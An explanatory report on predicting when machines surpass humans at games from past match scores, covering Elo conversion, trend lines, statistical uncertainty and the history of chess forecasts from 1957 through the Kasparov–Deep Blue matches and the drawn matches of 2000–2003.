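# Predicting when machines will beat humans from past match results, and how reliable such predictions are

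## How match scores are turned into a predicted date

Since at least the 1960s, people have tried to predict the year in which a machine would beat the best humans at some test of skill. Chess came first, then shogi (Japanese chess), Go and poker, and since 2024 AI systems have competed with expert humans at forecasting world events. Many of the predictions use a simple form of trend extrapolation, in which someone fits a line to the scores that successive machines have made against strong humans and extends it to the date when it reaches the human level.

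Suppose a computer program plays a strong human once a year and scores 15% of the points in the first match, 25% in the second and 35% in the third. A person with a pocket calculator can estimate in about a minute when the program will be clearly better than the human, but the estimate depends heavily on choices they may not notice making. The first is how to define "better".

### Three events that share a name

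People say a machine has surpassed humans when it meets any of three criteria. One is a first match win, when the machine takes more points than a strong human in a single match. Another is parity, when human and machine have the same expected score, which is the average share of the points a player should take if a win is worth 1, a draw half and a loss 0. The most demanding is clear superiority, when the machine leads by enough that the whole 95% interval for its result lies above parity. The 95% interval is the range of true values conventionally treated as plausible given the results.

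A machine needs some luck to win its first match, and the win can come well before parity. A machine that should score 36% against its opponent and draws 40% of its games still wins a six-game match about one time in nine. With several attempts, it has a fair chance of winning a match while it is still the weaker player. At exact parity, if half the games are draws, the machine wins such a match only 39% of the time, and 23% of matches are tied.

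Bets and headlines tend to be about match wins. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* reports that David Levy, an international master (the title below grandmaster), bet in 1968 that no computer would defeat him in a match by 1978. The best-known date in the field, May 11, 1997, also marks a match win. The Computer History Museum's *Defeating the World Chess Champion* gives it as the day a world chess champion first lost a match to a computer, and adds that the next two matches between a computer and a world champion were ties. The 1997 match had only six games, too few to show that the computer was clearly superior.

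To establish clear superiority, a machine needs either many games or a very large lead. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI agent won 877 of 1,069 rated games against humans at Generals.io, an online strategy game, and the lower bound on its win rate stayed above 50% against every band of opponents. It also beat one of the two highest-rated humans by 32 games to 18, but an equal player would do at least as well 3.2% of the time. The two-sided test that matches a 95% interval doubles this figure to about 6.5%, so a 64% win rate over 50 games is just short of establishing clear superiority over that opponent.

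### From a score to an Elo gap

To compare matches against different opponents, forecasters usually convert scores into Elo ratings. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised. Its absolute value means little, since adding 200 points to every player would change no prediction. What matters is the Elo gap, the difference between the human's rating and the machine's. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score is

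E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The expected score is one half at d = 0 and about 76% at d = 200. At d = 300, the power of ten is 10^(−0.75), or roughly 0.18, and 1/1.18 is about 85%, so the stronger player should take about 85 points in 100 games.

The lecture notes in University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) derive the formula from odds. The derivation gives each player odds of success, p/(1 − p), and sets the odds in a direct encounter to one player's odds divided by the other's. If each player's odds are written as an exponential of a strength number M, the division subtracts the exponents, so the result depends only on the difference between the two strengths. The constants 10 and 400 are convenient because they make a 200-point lead worth close to 75% of the points, and the US Chess Federation had already chosen 200 points as the width of a class of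 players.

Turning the formula round gives the gap that corresponds to a score:

d = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E))

FIDE (2023), the World Chess Federation, publishes a table that also converts scores into rating gaps, using a slightly different curve. A score of 15% gives −296 points in the table and −301 by the formula, 25% gives −193 and −191, and 35% gives −110 and −108. Neither method can calculate a gap for a score of 0% or 100%, because any sufficiently large gap would fit. FIDE enters a notional 800 points for both. If a machine loses every game, we therefore know that it is far behind but not by how much, so its rating gap can't be plotted on a graph.

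Adding the gap to the opponent's rating gives a performance rating, the rating at which a player's actual results against rated opponents would be exactly the expected ones. In the 1978 match for Levy's bet, the program CHESS 4.7 scored 1.5 points out of 6 against him, or 25%, which corresponds to a gap of −193 points. If Levy's rating was still the 2380 that Regan gives for the early 1970s, the program performed at 2187, around the level at which players start to be called masters. Regan also has a method that rates the quality of the moves and ignores the results, which puts the program's play in that match at 2120, give or take 490.

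Contests without games need another raw number, such as the Brier score (the average squared error of probability forecasts) or the head-to-head score, which measures one forecasting team's accuracy relative to another's. The line is fitted the same way.

### Drawing the line

The prediction itself is a division:

years to parity = Elo gap today / (machine's yearly gain − human's yearly gain)

The chess statistician Jeff Sonas used the same two quantities, the size of the gap and how much faster one side was improving. Sonas (2003), in *Man vs Machine*, puts the gap between top grandmasters and the best computers at roughly 300 points a decade earlier. If computers had then been gaining 50 points a year and grandmasters 5, parity would have been a little under seven years away (300/45). If grandmasters had been gaining 35 points a year, it would have been twenty years away. If both sides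 improve equally fast, the trend never reaches parity, so there is no crossing date.

Head-to-head scores already reflect the human's progress, because each one measures the gap between human and machine directly. The slope of the line is therefore the difference between their rates of improvement. For the program that scores 15%, 25% and 35%, the Elo gaps are −301, −191 and −108. The best-fitting straight line starts at about −297 and rises by 97 points a year, so it reaches zero about 3.1 years after the first match.

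Fitting a line to the raw percentages, without converting them to Elo, gives a different date. The scores rise by exactly 10 percentage points a year, so the raw line reaches 50% after 3.5 years, five months later than the Elo line. This gap is small, but it grows to a year for a score of 75%, which the raw line reaches after six years and the Elo line after five.

The main argument for using Elo gaps instead of raw scores is that Elo gaps have no upper or lower limit, while raw scores must stay between 0 and 100%. The raw scores lie on a perfectly straight line, but extending that line backwards gives the machine a negative score two years before the first match, and extending it forwards gives a score above 100% after eight and a half years. Goodness of fit therefore doesn't help in choosing between the two measures. The Elo gaps bend a little, closing by 110 points in the first year and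 83 in the second, and progress may not be steady on the Elo scale either.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of scale as a general problem in measuring AI. It compares developers whose spending on computing grows exponentially with developers whose budget stays fixed and who benefit only from better hardware and algorithms. It proves that the gap between the two eventually vanishes on any scale with a maximum, such as a win rate. The gap may last for ever on a scale with no maximum, such as Elo, which is the logarithm of a strength number that can grow without limit. In chess, engines may go on gaining Elo for a very long time, but their win rate against humans can hardly rise further, since a cheap smartphone can already defeat a world champion.

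Forecasters must also choose the shape of the curve. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits three shapes to the best AI scores on a series of tests. A straight line fits best on two sets of mathematics problems, an S-shaped logistic curve on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and a lopsided S-curve called a Gompertz on a programming test. The Gompertz curve levels off at 104%, although the maximum possible score is 100%. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) compares an S-curve with an exponential for the length of task that AI systems can complete. The S-curve fits better, but the model that contains it has more adjustable parameters, which makes a good fit easier to get. An exponential and an S-curve can both fit past results closely and then diverge, so a good fit to the past is weak evidence for a predicted date.

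### How little one match settles

Each point on the graph is an estimate, and a poor one if the match was short. The error depends on how often games are drawn, because a draw moves the score less than a win or a loss. Berg found in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* that equally matched players rated 2500 or above draw about half their games. In that case, the standard deviation of a single game's score is 0.35. Dividing by the square root of six gives 0.14 for the average of six games, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 times that, or 28 percentage points, to each side.

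So a 3–3 result between such players fits any true expected score from about 22% to about 78%, or about 220 Elo points either way. This uses the normal approximation, which treats the errors as following a bell curve. The full width, 440 points, is more than four years of progress at the rate in the example. The half-drawn rate is a long-run average, and a tied six-game match cannot contain exactly three draws because the other three games could not split evenly. The interval is about 174 points either way with four draws and about 271 with two.

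In the 1997 match, IBM's computer Deep Blue won two games against the world champion Garry Kasparov, lost one and drew three (GameSpot, *Deep Blue Sinks Kasparov*). Its score of 3.5 points out of 6 translates into a lead of 58 Elo points, with a 95% interval from about 140 points weaker than Kasparov to about 310 points stronger. If Deep Blue had kept scoring at exactly that rate, the two would have had to play 66 games before the interval excluded equal strength.

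When calculating an Elo interval from wins, draws and losses, it is easy to forget to divide by the square root of the number of games. The method printed in an appendix to *Expert-Driven Genetic Algorithms for Simulating Evaluation Functions* (2017), a chess-programming paper, leaves out this step, so it gives an interval that stays almost equally wide however many games are played.

With the correct method, an interval of 50 points either way takes about 94 games between evenly matched players, and one of 20 points takes nearly 600. Chess never had that much data. Regan counts games in the low hundreds across all notable human-computer contests held under standard tournament conditions over forty years, with at most a dozen for any major version of a machine. The US federation calls a rating provisional if it is based on 25 games or fewer.

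A short match can show which player is stronger if the gap is large. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), the program Obscuro played twenty games of Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only part of the board, against the world's strongest human player. It won sixteen and lost four. Two equal players would produce a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, only about 1.2% of the time. The match therefore established that Obscuro was stronger, but it left the size of the lead very uncertain. The exact 95% confidence interval for Obscuro's win rate runs from 56% to 94%, which corresponds to a lead of between 45 and nearly 490 Elo points. Anyone placing Obscuro on a trend line would have had to choose a point in that range.

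### Why the range of dates is lopsided

Errors in the individual matches carry over into the slope. Because the wait is calculated by dividing by the slope, overestimating the slope shifts the date more than underestimating it by the same amount. If the true slope is one and a half times the estimate, the wait shrinks by a third. If it is half the estimate, the wait doubles, and if it is a tenth, the wait is ten times as long. When a slope of zero is consistent with the data, so is the possibility that machines never beat humans.

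If each of the three yearly matches in the example has twenty games, with scores of 3, 5 and 7 points and a realistic share of draws, the estimated gain is 97 Elo points a year, with a 95% interval from about −9 to about 203. Fieller's theorem, the standard result for the ratio of two uncertain numbers, turns this into a range for the crossing date. The table gives that range, along with the ranges for longer matches with the same proportions of wins, draws and losses.

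| Games in each yearly match | Estimated crossing date | 95% range, in years after the first match |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.1 years | 1.9 to no upper limit |
| 40 | 3.1 years | 2.1 to 9.6 |
| 100 | 3.1 years | 2.4 to 5.0 |

The sixty games here, more than most machines ever played against one opponent, are not enough to rule out that parity will never come. The date of clear superiority is even less certain, because it comes after parity and also depends on how many games people are willing to play. In a twenty-game match with half the games drawn, the machine needs a rating lead of about 100 points before the confidence interval for its score lies entirely above 50%. The fitted line reaches that lead a year after parity.

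Athletics has a famous example of a very lopsided range. Tatem, Guerra and colleagues (2004), in *Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?*, fitted straight lines to a century of winning times in the men's and women's Olympic 100 metres. The lines cross at the 2156 Games. The 95% interval for the crossing runs from 2064 to 2788, or from 92 years before the estimate to 632 years after it.

Even that wide interval covers only the scatter of results around the line, and it assumes that a line is the right shape. Rohrer (2024), in *Researcher bias and the enduring gap between the world's fastest men and women*, argues that it was not. The gap between the men's and women's world records had essentially stopped narrowing in the 1980s, years before the projection appeared. Tatem and his colleagues used one race every four years, though world records or results from other competitions would have given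 them far more data. A similar earlier projection predicted that the women's marathon record would overtake the men's in 1998. Rohrer blames bias as well as method, because the questionable choices always favoured the claim that women would overtake men. A forecaster who hopes that humans or machines will win is just as free to choose the data.

### What the date takes for granted

A crossing date rests on six assumptions, and the history of human-machine contests has tested each of them.

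The predicted date depends on progress continuing at a steady rate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this as the basic limitation of trend extrapolation, which cannot foresee breakthroughs or plateaus. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) projects that AI capability will grow by 0.55 units a year on its own scale. It calls this forecast naive, partly because the trend may already have changed when developers introduced models that reason at length before they answer. If it did, a forecast made then from the older data would have predicted too little progress.

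Conditions must also be the same from one match to the next. A chess program that is strong in three-minute games may do less well against an opponent who has two hours to think, so Sonas left out blitz games (the fastest kind) when he collected results. If either player is rated 2400 or higher, FIDE counts a game toward its main rating list only if each player has at least 120 minutes. Smaller details such as the schedule matter too. Obscuro's human opponent played ten games a day for two days and could study the first ten overnight.

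Opponents need to be comparable, which is hard to ensure because a rating has meaning only within the group of players who produced it. Computers that mostly play each other can have ratings that look like human ones, but Regan points out that games between computers do not connect to the human rating system at all. The formula is also biased. Berg found that human underdogs score somewhat better than it predicts, while the weaker of two chess engines scores worse. If a machine behaves like a human underdog, a 15% score would mean that the true gap is larger than the 300 points the formula gives.

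The prediction also depends on the human baseline, meaning the particular people the machine is measured against and the date of their results. The method assumes that their strength is fixed or changes at a known rate, but champions improve, age and retire. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Kasparov's rating rose to a record 2820 in the year before the 1997 match. Rating scales can also change. In March 2024 FIDE raised the ratings of players below 2000 in a single step, so a player on 1000 points moved to 1400. Ratings above 2000 did not change, so comparisons with top players were unaffected, but a trend measured against club players would have shown a jump that did not reflect any change in skill.

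The prediction requires enough games, but getting them can conflict with the other assumptions. A forecaster who is short of data can pool results from several versions of a machine, from different opponents or from fast and slow games. This narrows the interval, but only by relying more heavily on the conditions and opponents being alike.

Finally, the line must not run into a ceiling near human level. Regan describes how a ceiling could arise in chess. If a strong program can draw 20% of its games against any opponent, it always scores at least 10%, so no opponent can show a rating more than about 380 points above it in their games. Something close to this has happened in correspondence chess, where players may take weeks over a move and may often consult engines. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) reports that stronger players there draw more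 often, until a draw is nearly inevitable at the highest ratings, and that elite ratings had stagnated under the old Elo-based system. A ceiling well above the best humans doesn't affect the crossing date, because the line passes parity before it flattens, but one near human level can let a machine match humans and then keep it from ever building a clear lead. Forecasting world events carries that risk from the outset, because some of what happens is chance that no amount of skill can predict.

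## Chess before 1997: rating trends and the date of Kasparov's defeat

For forty years people tried to predict when a computer would beat the world chess champion. Among the earliest were the artificial intelligence pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who said in a 1957 speech, published the following year, that a computer would be world champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage and the evidence they gave. They pointed to a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems, one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and several that knew "the rudiments of chess". They cited no match against a strong human, so they could not measure how far behind computers were or how quickly they were improving.

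The computer arrived thirty years late, but Simon did not accept that the prediction had failed. L. Stephen Coles asked him about it in the 1960s and reports in Dr. Dobb's *Computer Chess* that Simon had assumed more researchers would take up the problem, so he counted the ten years as ten years' worth of effort. In Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an email exchange, he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. However, the 1957 wording sets a limit of ten years and does not mention effort.

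In 1968 the computer scientist John McCarthy told David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, that a program would certainly beat him within ten years. Levy bet £500 against this and won. A computer did beat him in all four games of a match, but not until December 1989, according to the foreword in Thompson's *ComputerChess History* (1990).

### Extending the rating line

Programs had entered human tournaments since the late 1960s, so by the 1980s there were performance ratings, based on their results against rated opponents, from which to forecast their progress. In *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, Levy (1986) turned from betting to forecasting. Brute-force programs examine every possible move to a certain depth and make little attempt to pick out the promising ones. According to a summary in Phelps's *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (1993), a newsgroup discussion,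 Levy plotted the performance ratings of programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the trend, which reached the world champion's level in 1994.

The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil made much the same calculation with round numbers. He assumed that computers gained about 45 rating points a year while the best human rating stayed fixed, and concluded that computers would catch up in 1998.

Both men were working with a trend that can easily be checked against the milestones in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990). A program reached the level of an average tournament player, a rating of around 1500, in 1966. Others passed 2000 in 1979 and 2200 in 1983, and Deep Thought, built by Hsu and his colleagues, was rated 2552 by the summer of 1990. The best-fitting straight line through these four ratings rises 43 points a year.

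Coles projected human ratings as well as machine ratings. His machine line rises 40 points a year and his human line 2, and they meet in 1997 at a rating of about 2820, "plus or minus some 10 points". The year and the rating both turned out to be right, since Kasparov lost the 1997 match after entering it with his record rating of 2820. The margin of 10 points was still far too narrow. Coles gives the strongest machine of the time a rating of a little over 2550, and a line rising from there at 40 points a year would not have met the human line until about 2000. His fitted line must have run well above the best machine's actual rating.

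The rating scales cause a similar problem. Hsu and colleagues expected a future machine to play at 3400, which they called 500 points above Kasparov's record. That puts the record near 2900, at least 80 points above his highest FIDE rating by then. Deep Thought's rating came from the US federation, whose scale differs from FIDE's. At 40 points a year, an 80-point difference moves the crossing date by two years.

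The slope was a smaller source of error. The 620-point rise from 2200 in 1983 to 2820 would take fifteen and a half years at 40 points a year and just under fourteen at 45. Anyone who accepted the trend and got the starting level roughly right would have predicted a date in the second half of the 1990s.

### Projecting from search speed

The builders of chess machines could also make the forecast by working out how fast the next machine would be and converting that speed into rating points.

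A chess program looks ahead by trying its own moves, then the opponent's replies, then its replies to those. Each move by either side is called a ply. A typical position offers about 38 moves, so searching one ply deeper would mean examining about 38 times as many positions. Alpha-beta pruning skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move and cuts the factor to about six. In the 1970s programmers noticed that ratings rose almost linearly with depth, by about 200 points per ply. A machine that runs six times as fast can therefore search one ply deeper and should gain about 200 points.

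Hsu and colleagues planned a successor to Deep Thought that would examine a billion positions a second, more than 1,000 times as many as before. Each extra ply requires about six times as many positions, so a 1,000-fold speedup adds about 3.9 plies, or roughly 770 rating points. Deep Thought had been performing at just over 2600, so the projected rating was about 3400. The team thought speed alone would make the machine a serious challenger, and that with other improvements it might prevail "perhaps as soon as 1992".

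The rule of 200 points per ply came from programs much weaker than the planned machine, and others thought the gain would shrink as programs improved. Coles put it at about 100 points per ply above master level. Robinson (1995) assumed 40 points for each doubling of speed above a rating of 2500, extrapolating from experiments by Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, and warned against the overconfidence that had lost computer scientists their bets with Levy. According to *The new chess world champion* (2014), the estimated gain from a doubling fell from 50 points in about 2004 to nearer 30 a decade later.

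These differences greatly affect the forecast. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, worth 400 points at Robinson's rate. The new machine would then be rated about 3000, only 100 points above the figure Hsu and colleagues used for Kasparov. It should score 64% of the points against him, compared with 95% if it led by 500.

The schedule was also wrong. According to Chabris in *The Last Human Champion?*, the early plans called for 1,000 chess processors by 1992, which was too much for a team of three. The machine, by then called Deep Blue, did not play Kasparov until February 1996, when it had about 200 chips and examined about 100 million positions a second, a tenth of the planned speed.

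### What the experts guessed

Experts on average predicted a later date than the trend lines did. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players predicted when a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. The mean answer was 2005 and the median about 2000. The mean excludes anyone who answered "never", as the researcher David Cahlander did, so it understates how doubtful the group was.

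Feng-hsiung Hsu, who was designing the chips, predicted that a computer would beat the world champion in 1994, while Levy predicted 2014. Levy's own graph had pointed to 1994 three years earlier, so he evidently did not believe the trend would continue. Kasparov, the champion, also underestimated computers. In January 1988 he said there was "no way" a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, but Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later.

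Some of the disagreement may have arisen because people interpreted the question differently. In the 1993 newsgroup discussion, one contributor guessed that a machine would win a single game in 1996, which was correct, and a match in 2020. Another guessed 1993 and 2003. Robert Hyatt, who had taken part in the survey, said he had understood the question to mean a match for the title.

Hyatt had answered 2000 in the survey, but by 1993 he expected the computer's victory between 2010 and 2020. He changed his mind because of a weakness in his own program that he had puzzled over for two years. The program misjudged isolated passed pawns. A passed pawn has no enemy pawns in its way and may become a queen, but if it is isolated, no friendly pawn can defend it. A good human can usually tell whether such a pawn will win the game or be captured. The program could not, because the answer lay too many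 moves ahead. In a recent game it had created one, rated its position highly and then tied up its pieces so badly in defence that it was lucky to draw. Hyatt concluded that search was already deep enough and that the missing ingredient was chess knowledge.

Hyatt had identified a real problem, and the Deep Blue team later put a great deal of work into its program's judgment of positions. But a forecaster can know that a difficulty exists without knowing how long it will take to solve, or whether a faster machine can win without solving it. Rating trends include the effect of past difficulties that programmers overcame, and Hyatt was adding seventeen years or more for one that was simply more visible to him than the others had been.

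### A line through the Harvard Cup

Results from the Harvard Cup, a series of six tournaments between American grandmasters and chess programs from 1989 to 1995, show how a projection from match scores would have turned out. Each grandmaster played each program once, with 25 minutes per side. The calculation below was made for this report and uses four of the six events.

*Harvard Cup 1989* and *Harvard Cup 1991* give the scores for the first two Cups. *Sixth Harvard Cup UPDATE* (Chabris, 1995) reports that the computers scored 39% in the fifth, in 1994, which is consistent with the 18.5 points from 48 games that the individual scores imply. Chabris's *Humans win Sixth Harvard Cup, 23.5-12.5* (1995) gives the final result of the sixth. The Elo formula converts each score into a rating gap.

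| Year | Programs' points | Share of points | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 2.5 of 16 | 15.6% | −293 |
| 1991 | 4 of 16 | 25.0% | −191 |
| 1994 | 18.5 of 48 | 38.5% | −81 |
| 1995 | 12.5 of 36 | 34.7% | −110 |

If each event is dated only by year, the best-fitting straight line rises 33 points a year and reaches parity in 1997. Giving more weight to events with more games lowers the gain to 30 points a year, but the line still reaches parity in 1997.

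The data hardly support this apparent success. The 95% interval for the yearly gain runs from about −4 to 65 points, so the range for the crossing date starts in 1995 and has no upper limit. The date was also unstable. A line fitted after the 1994 event would have given a gain of 42 points a year and a crossing date late in 1995, but the programs lost by eleven points at the end of December 1995.

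The contest also differed from a match with Kasparov. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computers Move Closer To Checkmating Humans* points out that the short games favoured the computers and that the grandmasters were weaker than Kasparov. Both differences would make the predicted crossing date earlier. But the later programs ran on personal computers, while the 1989 field included Deep Thought and two other machines with purpose-built chess hardware, so the line understates how fast the software for ordinary computers was improving. The line's date matches the year of Kasparov's defeat partly by luck.

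In a discussion of the 1995 event, Mark Schreiber objected that the team average mixed strong programs with weak ones, and proposed following the best program instead. By his figures, the best performance rating rose from 2588 in 1993 to 2895 in 1994, when WChess scored five points out of six. On that measure, machines had already overtaken most grandmasters. A year later, WChess scored one and a half out of six, with a performance rating of 2358. The best of several six-game results usually comes from a strong program that was also lucky, so a trend through the best results is even less reliable than one through the averages.

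### The matches of 1996 and 1997

Deep Blue had played so little before it met Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996 that nobody knew its strength. Chabris found that expert forecasts ranged from a 4–2 win for the machine to a 6–0 win for Kasparov. Deep Blue won the opening game, the first that a reigning champion had lost to a computer under the standard time limit. The match was tied 2–2 after four games, and Kasparov offered a draw in the fifth. The IBM team declined because they saw the match as an experiment, although the machine evaluated its position as slightly worse. Deep Blue lost that game and the next, so Kasparov won 4–2. Two points out of six implies that Deep Blue was 120 Elo points weaker than Kasparov, with a 95% interval from about 580 points weaker to 90 stronger.

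Before the rematch in New York in May 1997, IBM doubled the machine's speed to 200 million positions a second, and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked full-time on its chess knowledge. Most experts still expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. They relied on the end of the previous match, when he had seemed to get stronger with every game, and knew little about what had changed since.

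Deep Blue won 3.5–2.5, and two mistakes by Kasparov decided the match. He resigned the second game in a drawable position, and in the sixth he made a well-known opening blunder on his seventh move and lost in 19 moves. If he had drawn the second game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3, and the forecasters who named 1997 would have been wrong.

The two matches also give a rough test of the rule that each ply adds 200 points. If Deep Thought is rated 2600 at 750,000 positions a second and Kasparov 2900, the rule predicts that Deep Blue would score about ten points from the twelve games, but it scored five and a half. Robinson's 40 points per doubling predicts six. Neither calculation allows for Deep Blue's better chess knowledge, which should have raised its score, so the 200-point rule's overestimate is, if anything, larger than these figures show.

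### How the predictions scored

After the New York match, Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of predictions to see who had come close and how far off they were. The table compares the main predictions with the date of Kasparov's defeat, May 1997.

| Prediction | Basis | Date named | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | no match data | by 1967 | 30 years early |
| Levy's graph, 1986 | ratings of programs, 1967–1985 | 1994 | 3 years early |
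| Edmonton survey, 1989 | judgment, median answer | about 2000 | 3 years late |
| Edmonton survey, 1989 | judgment, mean answer | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Kurzweil | gain of 45 points a year | 1998 | 1 year late |
| Deep Thought's builders, 1990 | search speed | perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
| Hyatt, 1993 | judgment | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years late |
| Coles, about 1993 | two rating lines | 1997 | none |

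The rating trends came closest to the actual date, although they predict when machines will reach parity and the table compares them with the date of a match win. Levy recognised this difference. After comparing the educated guesses with two extrapolations, one from positions examined per second and the other from the yearly improvement in playing strength, he asked whether the match result meant that Deep Blue was now stronger than Kasparov. He answered that it clearly belonged among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* is more sceptical, arguing that Kasparov played the better chess but failed to convert his chances, and that Deep Blue had yet to show it could beat the other leading grandmasters.

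AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the crossing to 2006, when a program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list first had a higher rating than any human. If that is right, the mean guess in Edmonton was a year out and the date from Levy's graph was twelve years early. However, the Swedish list is weak evidence for the date because it rates programs by their games against each other. Parity probably came between Kasparov's defeat in 1997 and 2006, but no one played enough games to establish exactly when.

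Predictions from the rating trends fell within a few years of one another and of the first match win, much closer than could be expected from a trend through a handful of matches. One reason is the length of the record. If the ratings at the two ends of a trend were each wrong by 100 points, in opposite directions, the estimated gain would change by 11 points a year over the eighteen years of Levy's data. Over the six years of the Harvard Cup, it would change by 33 points a year, as much as the whole estimate.

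Forecasters could also rate programs and people on the same scale. *Brute Force in Chess and Science* quotes Levy's 1986 remark that in chess "concrete methods exist for calibrating the success or failure of the program". Deep Thought earned its rating in dozens of games against rated humans, including ten against grandmasters and fourteen against international masters. Coles estimated that human ratings rose by only about 2 points a year, so an error in that rate could have little effect on a forecast.

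Moravec's *Robot* (1998) shows computer ratings rising from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year, and attributes the rise mainly to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found similarly steady progress in the Swedish ratings from 1984 to 2018, with the largest jump equal to four years of progress.

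Each doubling of hardware speed added fewer rating points as the programs got stronger, so a steady rate of doubling would have bent the line downwards. The line stayed nearly straight because the doublings came more quickly. A ten-millionfold increase in speed over 41 years is about 23 doublings, or a little more than one every two years. Deep Thought's team and IBM managed eight in the nine years to 1997, by designing their own chips and running hundreds of them in parallel. Nobody could have predicted from the 1986 rating graph that a large company would pay for this. According to Chabris, IBM's project was nearly cancelled more than once.

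## Chess from 1998 to 2006: a run of drawn matches read as a lasting balance

IBM refused Kasparov a rematch and dismantled Deep Blue, so after 1997 the top players faced commercial programs such as Fritz and Junior. These ran on ordinary processors and examined far fewer positions a second than Deep Blue. For several years, their matches against the world's best players ended in draws. In October 2003 Jeff Sonas studied the results and concluded that humans and computers might still be evenly matched in ten years. A year later the computers began to win, and in December 2006 a commercial program beat the world champion.

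Sonas avoided most of the mistakes of earlier forecasters. He collected hundreds of games, separated strong opponents from weaker ones, and said how unsure he was.

### Seven level scores

For the first article in his series, Sonas collected all the games he could find between programs on up-to-date hardware and humans rated 2700 or more, roughly the top twenty players in the world. He then added up the score in each match or tournament. The last seven had all finished level, and neither side had won one for five years.

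At the Dortmund tournament in July 2000, Deep Junior broke even against five opponents rated above 2700, with one win, one loss and three draws. In October 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, led Deep Fritz 3–1 after four games in Bahrain, but the match ended 4–4. Kasparov and Deep Junior drew 3–3 in New York early in 2003.

At typical draw rates, even equally strong players tie only about one in four six-game matches, and they tie longer matches less often. Seven tied matches in a row therefore required some luck.

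Some of the ties also depended on decisions that could have gone the other way. In the last game against Deep Junior, Kasparov gave up a rook for a lesser piece and a pawn, then offered a draw. According to FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* (2003), the computer's team declined and then agreed two moves later. Kasparov said afterwards he had been afraid of blundering. In Bahrain, Kramnik led by a point when he sacrificed a piece in the sixth game for an attack that failed. He resigned, but later analysis suggested he could have drawn, which would have won him the match if the other results had stayed the same.

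In these three events, each side won four of the 19 games and the other eleven were drawn. That result is consistent with a true gap of up to about 100 Elo points in either direction, so the machines could already have been well ahead or still well behind.

### Progress against everyone except the best

In his second article, published on the website of the chess software company ChessBase, Sonas examined how fast the gap was changing. He used 742 games from the previous fifteen years between humans with FIDE ratings and programs that ranked among the top eight of their day. He grouped the games into three-year spans, calculated a performance rating for each span, and found that the programs had gained about 30 points a year.

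Sonas split the human opponents at a rating of 2550, which separated roughly the top 200 players from everyone else. Most forecasters would have skipped this step and predicted that the machines, already level with the top twenty, would soon become stronger than them.

Against the weaker group, the programs were improving fast. Until mid-2001 they had hardly ever finished a tournament with four more wins than losses. Since then, five programs had played in seven such events, and every one had finished four to seven wins ahead. Against players rated 2550 to 2700, Sonas found no improvement. These players were scoring 35% to 40%, as they had a few years earlier, which put the programs 70 to 110 rating points ahead. He inferred that the overall trend came from programs getting better at beating lesser players, and that the best humans were improving as quickly as the machines.

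It made sense to separate the groups because Sonas, in *Computers vs computers and humans* (2003), written two months earlier, had found signs that the strongest programs scored better than their ratings predicted against players above 2600, and worse than predicted against much weaker ones. But splitting the data left very few games against the strongest players. *More Inferences from Chris Carson's Data* (Koroljow, 2000) analysed 168 games that programs had played against rated humans by July 2000, and listed every opponent's rating. Only 34 of those opponents were rated 2550 or more, and seven were above 2700.

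If Sonas had 34 games against strong players in each of two neighbouring three-year spans, with two-fifths of them drawn, the 95% interval for the change in the programs' strength would extend about 130 points to each side of the estimate. A gain of 30 points a year adds up to 90 points in three years, so it would lie within the interval even if the measured change were zero. If the programs were gaining at that rate, the measured change would be zero or negative about one time in twelve. Sonas's flat line was some evidence that progress had stopped, but not enough to rule out continued progress at the old rate.

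### Five forecasts from one set of ratings

The choice of years mattered as much as the choice of opponents. Sonas's third article, *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (2003), gives the programs' performance rating as 2444 for 1995–1997 and 2647 for 1998–2000, a gain of 203 points. For 2001–2003 the rating was 2709, a gain of only 62.

The table starts from a rating of 2709 for the programs in mid-2002 and shows when they would have reached 2830, Kasparov's rating in late 2003, at each rate of improvement a forecaster could have calculated from Sonas's figures.

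| Evidence for the rate | Gain per year | Year the programs reach 2830 |
|---|---|---|
| From 1995–1997 to 1998–2000 | 68 | 2004 |
| From 1995–1997 to 2001–2003 | 44 | 2005 |
| All fifteen years | 30 | 2006 |
| From 1998–2000 to 2001–2003 | 21 | 2008 |
| Recent games against players rated 2550 or more | 0 | never |

Sonas relied on the last row. The dates are for an average of the leading programs, so the best program would have arrived sooner.

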